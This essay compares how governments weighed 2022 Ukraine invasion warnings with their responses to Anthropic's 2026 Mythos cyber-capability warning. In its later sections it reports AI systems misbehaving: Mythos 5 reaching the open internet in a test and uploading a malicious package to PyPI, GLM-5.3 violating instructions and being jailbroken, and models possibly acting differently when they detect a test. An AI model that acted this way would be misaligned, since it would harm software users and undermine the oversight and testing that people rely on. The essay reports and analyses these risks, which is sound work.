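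In practice the officials see only a warning based on the evidence. Suppose Washington would issue the warning with a probability of 0.8 if Russia were planning an invasion and 0.04 if it weren't. The warning is still 20 times as likely if an invasion is planned. Now suppose the officials suspect that Washington may have political reasons for raising the alarm, and think there is a 50 per cent chance that it would warn with a probability of 0.8 whatever Russia was doing. If no invasion is planned, the probability of a warning is then 0.42, halfway between 0.8 and 0.04. The warning is now only about 1.9 times as likely if an invasion is planned (0.8 divided by 0.42), so the officials' estimates barely change.

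| Starting estimate | After a trusted warning | After a warning that is half suspected of being political |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 32% |
| 2% | 29% | about 4% |

Even slight suspicion weakens a warning. If the officials put the chance that Washington would warn regardless at only 10 per cent, the ratio falls from 20 to about 7. At 50 per cent it can never exceed two, however good the American intelligence, because the officials cannot tell a well-founded warning from a political one. Evidence they can check themselves would help, as would a reason to think that Washington would not have warned without cause. Distrust therefore probably did the most harm to the claims about Putin's plan, which Paris had no way to check.

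The same arithmetic shows why the seven biases are hard to rank. A German official recalled that Berlin put the risk of invasion at about one in ten. In this example an official could reach 10 per cent by starting at about 5.5 per cent and half-trusting the warning, or by starting at about 0.6 per cent and trusting it completely. His final estimate would be the same whether his problem was distrust of the source or a fixed idea about Putin.

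### Preparing for an unlikely event

A government should act on such an estimate if it exceeds the action threshold, which is the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would avert. If preparing would avert a loss ten times its cost, the threshold is 10 per cent.

At 29 per cent, the second official can truthfully tell his minister that an invasion is unlikely, but the minister should still prepare for one. So should a minister whose adviser started at 20 per cent, half-distrusts the warning and ends at 32 per cent, which is also far above the threshold. With these figures, only the adviser who combines the low starting point with the distrust, and ends at 4 per cent, has a reason to do nothing. The Hague study's coding would not show this difference, because it would count governments at 29 per cent and at 4 per cent alike as thinking an invasion unlikely.

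Even a very small chance of invasion justified the planning that Sullivan asked of doubtful allies. Sending weapons required a higher chance, and not only because of their price. Norway and Romania expected an invasion but sent no weapons, apparently because they feared making the crisis worse.

The formula assumes that preparing does not affect whether the attack happens. Suppose that a war would cause losses of 100, and that weapons costing 1 would reduce them to 90. If the chance of war is 29 per cent, the expected loss is 29 without the weapons and 27.1 with them, including their cost, so sending them saves 1.9. That saving disappears if the weapons also raise the chance of war by just over two percentage points, and nearly doubles if they lower it by two points.

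The fear of provoking Russia was a serious argument, even though Sweijs and colleagues class it as a bias. It becomes a bias when nobody tries to estimate how much an action would provoke Russia. American officials debated whether large shipments of weapons would give Putin a justification for something he had not yet decided to do. The British had the same debate over their anti-tank missiles and put deterrence first. The intelligence about Russia's plan should have weakened the fear, since a leader who is already preparing to seize Kyiv has less need of a pretext. Distrusting that intelligence therefore lowered a government's estimate of the danger and also made sending weapons look riskier.

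## Claude Mythos Preview: how governments received an AI capability warning in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. As in 2022, governments had to judge a warning about harm that had not happened yet. French officers had suspected Washington of political motives then, and a company has an even clearer reason to exaggerate when it calls its own product dangerously powerful. But testers could test the model directly, which nobody could do with Putin's intentions, and within ten days a British government institute had published results.

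### What Anthropic announced

Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models, which write text and code and can carry out long computer tasks on their own. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest existing level of capability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability that came from its general skill at writing and reasoning about code.

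Finding a flaw means noticing a programming mistake that an attacker might be able to use, and exploiting it means working out how to use it, for example to take control of the machine. An attacker needs both skills, and much of the later argument about Mythos came from people treating them as the same skill.

Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The company described three examples that developers had already fixed. For many of the others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document that can't be used to recover the document. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again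 and confirm that the company had the same details in April. The hashes let Anthropic commit to its evidence without helping attackers, but they can't show that a flaw is serious.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million worth of free use. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, as saying Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to match it within a few months, and Chinese models that anyone can download to follow a year to 18 months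 later.

Outsiders could check the model's abilities immediately and Clark's forecast within a few months. Anthropic's statement that the consequences "could be severe" was much harder to check, because it included no date or probability.

### What the testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a dangerous-capability evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, testing whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to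 finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had a way in, but could not say how it would do against good defences. The testers had directed the model to attack and given it network access. The simulated company had no security staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly succeed three times in ten.

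In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished the company network in six out of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, finished the company network in three out of ten, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview in April. So Clark's forecast that others would soon catch up was already coming true.

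AISI also measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster trend. AISI could not say by how much, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

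The broadest review came on 11 June from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen standard tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits security flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. On the earlier trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared around November 2026. The seven-month lead is a rough measure of how much notice the April warning gave defenders, though a competitor that also ran ahead of the trend would shorten that notice.

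Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But the $100 million could explain the rise, because companies that suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them even with an older model. Separating the effect of the new model from that of the extra spending would require running the old and new models over the same code with the same budget.

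The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, came fairly close to such a test, since they had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary software, where many more flaws remain. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. That saves human time, which is scarce when a model can produce more reports than people can read.

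### Was it an advertisement?

Some people immediately suspected that Anthropic was promoting its product. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a researcher who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The researcher did not doubt some of the results, but objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know under what conditions it had found the flaws or how much humans had helped. Anthropic had picked the examples. It was also about to start the process of going public, and a model too dangerous to sell suggests to investors that the company is ahead of its rivals.

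Withholding the model cost Anthropic sales, but this is only weak evidence of sincerity because the partners, which included some of the world's largest companies, were to pay for the model once their free use ran out.

Better evidence came from people with no reason to help the company. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had often criticised Anthropic and accused it of scaremongering. He said that one always has to ask whether its warnings are "part of their Chicken Little routine", but he judged this one "more on the real side", because a model that gets better at writing code will also get better at finding the mistakes in it. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had published an alarmed video about Mythos days after the announcement, later called himself "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been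 overstated?*).

The charge that the announcement was marketing gives a reason Anthropic might have exaggerated, but does not show that it did. In early April a government could reasonably have given the announcement little weight, since a company with a weaker model might have said much the same. Once AISI had published its results, officials no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word for the jump in ability. They still had to rely on it for how serious most of the thousands of flaws were, and nobody had tested the claim about severe consequences.

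Later critics tended to argue that Mythos was one good model among several. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to play down the danger, because they were asking for the return of a product that many of them used. Their claim also fits Clark's forecast. It would have done little to reassure a government worried about attackers, who would have several capable models to choose from.

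### Washington's first response

The US government responded on the day of the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. The speed suggests that officials had heard about the model beforehand, and Anthropic said it had been discussing the model with them. The step was also easy to take, since many of the bankers were already in Washington and checking defences is worthwhile even if a warning turns out to be exaggerated.

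The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but a judge blocked the order in March. The Pentagon also declared the company a "supply chain risk". Yet on 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the White House called the talks "productive and constructive". When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

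By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using the model. This is probably the best evidence of what American specialists thought, because the agency relied on a supplier that its own department called a danger. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model too. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves, did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff since Trump took office, and he was proposing to cut its budget by up to $707 million.

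CISA got full access only in June, about two months after the NSA (Yildirim 2026, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*). So during those months, the agency that had to pass the warning on to hospitals and power companies relied on what others told it.

### What Senator Warner said the NSA had told him

On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for a law that would require companies to have advanced models tested before release.

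An American official later gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said the model had identified flaws in highly secure systems within hours during a test run by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. "Broke into" implies that the model both found and exploited flaws, but the official confirmed only that it found them. The NSA declined to comment.

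Shashank Joshi had quoted Warner in *The Economist*. When social media users presented the quotation as news of a confirmed breach, Joshi wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out such caveats. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains how the remark lost its context.

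Even the milder account is alarming, since these systems should be among the best protected in the country. But the public does not know what access the testers started with, how serious the flaws were, or how long human teams had taken to find similar ones, so nobody outside the government can say how far the result goes beyond AISI's. Warner may have quoted Rudd exactly, and Rudd may have been speaking loosely. Only people at one agency could have cleared this up, and the agency would not discuss it.

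### Eighteen days of export controls

Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June creating a voluntary arrangement for developers to offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with safeguards that limit its use for hacking. It gave only approved organisations access to Mythos 5 itself.

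On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly came after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

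Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak technique found a few minor flaws, all previously known, that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that probably no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

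Anthropic raised the alarm in April, and in June it told the government not to overreact. The two positions are compatible, because the April warning concerned a model without the kind of safeguards Fable 5 had, and the June dispute was over whether those safeguards worked well enough. But Anthropic's argument served its commercial interest both times, and this time no independent tester published a verdict on the particular jailbreak. The government did not publish its evidence either. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames the episode partly on the lack of a "shared factual basis", which left both sides making up the rules as they went along.

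According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the government had public evidence for fearing that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but finds no precedent for responding by requiring a licence for every foreigner in every country. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

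On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that, as terms of the withdrawal, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on procedures for future ones, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners.

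The order showed that senior officials took the danger seriously, but it did some harm to the defenders. It cut off Britain's AISI, which had published the best independent test of the model. It also took both models away from the security teams using them, which is why the hundred experts wrote their letter.

### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June, while the controls were still in force, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies published a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They expected frontier models to exceed industry's current expectations, with large effects on both attack and defence.

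The agencies did not name Mythos or Anthropic, and their warning was broader than some headlines suggested. They wrote that breaches "will occur", as breaches already did every week, and that preparation could keep a breach from growing into a major crisis. Gizmodo reported that catastrophes were imminent, but the "months" in the warning referred to how soon AI would change attack and defence. The agencies gave no probability of any particular harm and no date by which anyone could judge the warning wrong.

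The statement is therefore weak as a forecast but more useful as advice. The agencies asked company boards to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can log in to important systems, and rehearse for an attack. They said none of this was new, and most of it is worth doing even if the warning is exaggerated.

As in 2022, agreement among five governments that share intelligence is weaker evidence than five separate judgments would be. The statement did make the American government's public position clear. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, signed it six days after Senator Warner's office announced that Warner had pressed him about the agency's staff and budget cuts.

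### Europe asks for access

German officials accepted the warning quickly. heise's *Anthropic AI Mythos* reports that by 11 April Claudia Plattner, president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), was in contact with Anthropic and expected "upheavals" in how people deal with security flaws. Christian Sewing, head of the German banking association, was calmer, saying on 20 April that banks had to consider the model in daily risk management but that it was no cause for panic (Bloomberg's *German Banks Aren’t Panicking Over Mythos AI Threat, Sewing Says* (2026)). Reuters' *Germany’s finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid ‘substantial’ AI risks* (2026) reports that in May the financial regulator, BaFin, called the cyber risks from advances in AI "substantial" and said a new division would carry out targeted inspections.

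Europeans complained mainly about who could use the model. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have it, partly to avoid giving American companies an unfair advantage (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). By 11 May the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, while OpenAI had just offered the EU its own cybersecurity model. The White House opposed letting Anthropic share Mythos more widely, and Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, quotes a French member of the European Parliament who thought Europe could not claim autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". A researcher at Cambridge suggested a simpler reason for the EU's lack of access, which was that its AI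 Office, unlike AISI, did not yet have a record as a tester.

Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May to demand that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to the model. Anthropic offered access around the end of the month, and the two sides then negotiated over how ENISA would keep the model secure. The export controls interrupted everyone's access for part of June. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concluded that the EU is merely "queuing" if it needs permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure.

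ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The EU gained the power on 2 August to enforce its AI Act against developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Commission had said it would use its powers to get access if necessary. The Commission has not said whether that threat influenced Anthropic or which version of Mythos ENISA received.

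### Did access go with belief?

| Body | Access | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Tested the model in April, lost access in June | Published detailed results and their limits |
| NSA (United States) | Using it by mid-April | Declined to discuss its tests, signed the June statement |
| CISA (United States) | A briefing in April, full access in June | Signed the June statement |
| BSI (Germany) | In contact with Anthropic in April | Expected "upheavals" |
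| European Commission and ENISA | Offered to ENISA around the end of May, testing by September | Asked repeatedly for access |

Officials with access to the model believed the warning, and so did most officials without it. The BSI expected upheavals within days of the announcement, and BaFin announced inspections. Officials in Brussels spent months asking for access, which suggests they did not think the warning was hype, though some cared about fair competition and European independence as much as about security.

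Access mattered more for what a government could say. AISI could tell a company that the model was able to attack small, poorly defended networks, and that its tests did not cover strong defences. The BSI could give only a general warning. The NSA probably knew more than either, but the public learned about its tests from a senator's remark and an anonymous correction. Governments without access relied on the same two sources, Anthropic's announcement and AISI's tests, so their agreement adds little evidence.

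Governments could believe the warning without committing to much, because asking banks to check their defences or announcing inspections takes little effort. The export controls were a bigger commitment, and the government dropped them after 18 days.

### What came of the warning

The forecast that other companies would catch up was correct. GPT-5.5 matched AISI's first result on the company network within weeks, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a warning about its cyber abilities. Clark's forecast about downloadable Chinese models extends to 2027 or later, so December 2026 is too early to call it wrong.

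By late spring, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners in the defensive work had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Mozilla fixed more than 400 security bugs in Firefox in April alone, and Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 in its own systems, 400 of them serious. The number of flaws found overstates the gain in safety, because a flaw remains dangerous until its developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

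The evidence on harm is thinner. In June sceptics could point out that GPT-5.5 had launched without a cyber catastrophe. In early August German security agencies warned that attackers were increasingly using advanced models to automate and expand their operations, and that attacking had become easier, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents (*German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats*, 2026). Anthropic had predicted this kind of gradual worsening in its announcement, with more frequent and destructive attacks. But the warning does not show that a Mythos-class model was responsible, and attackers rarely reveal which tools they used. If severe attacks failed to appear, Anthropic could credit the repairs, much as Washington could have credited its disclosures if Russia had not invaded.

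The April announcement was about people who might misuse the model, but one harm came unexpectedly from Anthropic's own tests. In September the company disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software used by programmers around the world.

Governments changed less than one might expect from the alarm that spring. The United States had a voluntary review before release and, after the Lutnick letter, a set of promises from one company, but neither included the testing requirement Warner wanted. Europe's new powers came from a law it had passed before Mythos was known. AISI began building harder tests in which models had to overcome active defences.

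On 6 October Anthropic relaxed its own restrictions. It moved the Glasswing members into a larger scheme with three levels of access, open to any security professional who qualifies. The models on offer included Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model it had judged too dangerous to release in April.

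## Where the comparison between war warnings and AI warnings holds, and where it fails

By the time Anthropic relaxed its restrictions in October 2026, anyone could download a Chinese model with similar hacking abilities. The danger the company had warned of in April had arrived, but there was no clear date when it did, whereas Russia's invasion confirmed the warnings about Ukraine on a single day, 24 February 2022.

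| Point | Warnings of the 2022 invasion | Warnings about a dangerous AI model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Satellites could count troops | Testers can run the model | Yes, and AI is easier to measure |
| Intent | One leader's decision | Many possible users, or the model's own tendencies | Only in part |
| Evidence | Secret sources that nobody could show | Tests that a doubter could repeat | No in principle, often yes in practice |
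| The warner | A state with a damaged record | A company that sells the product | Yes, for the distrust it causes |
| Mirror-imaging | Assuming that Putin saw the costs as Paris did | Judging unseen models by familiar ones, and rivals by oneself | Loosely |
| Time | The invasion settled the argument | Abilities spread over months | No |
| Disclosure | Risked sources but did not help Russia attack | Can show attackers where to look | No, for software flaws |

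### Many possible attackers

In 2022 the forecast depended on Putin's decision. A warning about the misuse of an AI model concerns thousands of people whom nobody can identify, so no agency can track each person's intentions. As a group, though, they can be easier to predict than Putin was. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model lets 10,000 people carry out a damaging attack, and that each has one chance in 10,000 of trying it within a year. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 63 per cent. If the next model lets 50,000 people carry out the attack, the chance rises above 99 per cent, even if each person is no more likely to try.

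French officials doubted that Russia would invade because an invasion would be so self-defeating for Putin. That kind of doubt carries little weight against a forecast of AI misuse, which doesn't depend on any particular person being reckless. So the old maxim that intelligence should judge only capability, which served ministers badly in 2022, suits AI misuse rather well. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies followed this reasoning in their June statement. On his reading, they had concluded that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities in friendly hands, so organisations had to be ready whoever the attackers were.

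The maxim works less well for rarer and worse harms. Suppose only ten groups in the world could use a model to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a year. The total risk is about 1 per cent. If a spy reports that one group is actively trying, and its chance is really one in five, the total rises to about 21 per cent. Intent therefore matters again for such harms, and so do the secret sources that can reveal it.

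Hersman expects warnings about biology to be more ambiguous than the one about Mythos. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so the path from ability to misuse is clear, but there are very few cases of biological misuse to learn from. What governments know about hostile groups' efforts to get biological weapons is highly classified. She cites a benchmark on which AI models had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists by 2025, but notes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. An official given that score would be in much the same position as one who had counted Russian tanks and still had to judge whether they could take Kyiv.

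### Tendencies in place of intent

Some AI warnings are about what a model might do without being asked. No hostile person is involved, and the closest thing to intent is the model's tendencies, that is, how often it does a given thing in a given kind of situation. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a badly configured test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Irregular found that it could complete multi-stage attacks and that, in separate evaluations, it violated its instructions.

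Testers can study an AI model's tendencies by putting it in the same situation a thousand times and counting what it does, which nobody could do with Putin. But a thousand runs may be too few. A model that does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks would pass 1,000 tests without doing it about 90 per cent of the time. If people then gave it a million tasks a day, it would do the harmful thing about 100 times daily.

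Testers also try only the situations they think of, and the incident with Mythos 5 arose in a situation Anthropic had not intended. A model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. If so, its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, just as the calm of the Russian soldiers near Gomel was weak evidence about an invasion plan they had not been told of.

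AI also gives analysts fewer indicators to watch. An army needs weeks to bring up ammunition and blood supplies, and Grabo's method depended on that time. A model that takes a harmful action in the middle of a task may need only seconds, with nothing to see outside the computer.

### Tests that a doubter could repeat

When a reporter asked for evidence of Russia's staged video, the State Department could not produce a recording without endangering its source. An AI developer can let doubters run the test themselves. This works best for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Epoch AI and Irregular all examined GLM-5.3 within about two months, without having to ask its developer, Z.ai, for access.

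The developer of a closed model decides who can examine it. CISA and the EU's ENISA both waited months for access to Mythos models. An outside check is most useful before release, when usually only the developer can run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares only models the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

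Some tests are also too dangerous to publish. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen contains the questions that person would ask and the correct answers, so most readers see only a score. They are in much the same position as an ally who was told that Russia planned to seize Kyiv but not how Washington knew. Governments could have specialists with security clearance examine the questions, but that would do little to convince a sceptical public.

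Repeating a test also confirms only what the test measures. Another laboratory with access to the model could confirm AISI's result on the simulated company network, but it would still have to forecast whether real attackers would cause severe harm.

Grabo found that evidence of a coming attack often gets worse as the attack approaches. Evidence about an AI model instead gets better with time, because outsiders can examine the model most freely once its weights are public, but by then nobody can withdraw it.

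### When the warner sells the product

The memory of Iraq and Kabul made American warnings in 2022 harder to believe, just as an AI company's interest in sales makes its warnings harder to believe. In both cases, even good evidence does little to persuade doubters if they suspect that the warner would have raised the alarm regardless of the facts.

Unlike Washington in 2022, however, an AI company makes the thing it warns about. It can hold the product back, so a government can judge the warning partly by what the company gives up. But the company also has reasons to keep quiet, because it may lose customers if it reveals something alarming in its own model, whereas a state that sees a hostile army gathering normally wants its allies to know. Doubters in 2022 worried that Washington was warning too readily, but governments dealing with AI companies also have to worry that a company will not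 warn them at all.

A company loses nothing by publishing a warning about a competitor and may gain business. On 29 September, Anthropic published such a warning, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. This comparison flatters Anthropic, but anyone who doubts the figures for GLM-5.3 can download the model and test it. CAISI had also already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking in its own assessment, published on 17 September. CAISI doesn't sell models, though it isn't neutral either, because it belongs to a government that competes with China.

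### Judging by what is familiar

People fall into a looser version of mirror-imaging when they judge an AI system they have not seen by one they know. An official may have formed his view of AI from a chatbot he tried a year ago. If the trend AISI estimated in February 2026 has held, the best model of a year ago could manage hacking tasks only about a sixth as long as today's best model can, and unreleased models may be further ahead.

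Some people repeat the mistake made before the invasion and expect rivals to behave as they would. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview, and in August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

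By mid-September the weights were public anyway. A developer can screen requests and monitor work only on computers it controls, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave those systems out. The copy keeps its safety training, but Anthropic's tests suggest that this was easy to get around. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of the previous version, GLM-5.2, by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the model refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Anyone who expected Z.ai to act like Anthropic would have correctly predicted the delay but overestimated how much it would achieve.

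The word "cheated" in the headline about GLM-5.3 invites a similar mistake, because it suggests a person who knows the rule and hopes to get away with breaking it. Irregular recorded instruction violations, which a model can produce without anything like a human motive, though they may still be harmful.

### How much warning time a company can give

Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022 ended the argument about whether it would attack. Warnings about AI have no equivalent date, but the day when people can download a model as capable as the one in the warning matters more than most. After that, no company can restrict who uses the model. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of warning time.

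Raschka measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a defender who wants to know how long a lead lasts should use the 64-day figure.

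Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking, the usual subject of these warnings, than they do overall. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Lee and Barry (2026), found GLM-5.3 at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous generation of open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of the overall lag, which were about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

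| Estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | about 3 months |

The measured gap between open-weight and frontier models also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some public questions probably end up in training data, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

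In April, Jack Clark of Anthropic forecast that downloadable Chinese models would catch up with Mythos Preview in a year to 18 months. They seem to have done so in less than six months. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived".

A few months' notice gives defenders little time. If developers need two months to fix the flaws a new model finds, and users take another three to install the fixes, defenders need five months in total, so seven months' notice would be enough but four would not. A company can give governments more notice by telling them when it first measures an ability instead of waiting until launch.

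Defenders have one advantage over Ukraine. If Zelensky had mobilised early, Russia could have waited while the cost of mobilisation grew. But once a developer fixes a flaw, it stays fixed no matter when attackers get the model, so early work is not wasted in the same way, even if later models find flaws that earlier ones missed.

### The PHP flaws

American disclosures in 2022 may have led to the loss of intelligence sources, but they did not teach Russia how to attack, because Russia already knew its own plan. Publishing a software flaw can teach attackers how to exploit it, as happened in October 2026 with PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites.

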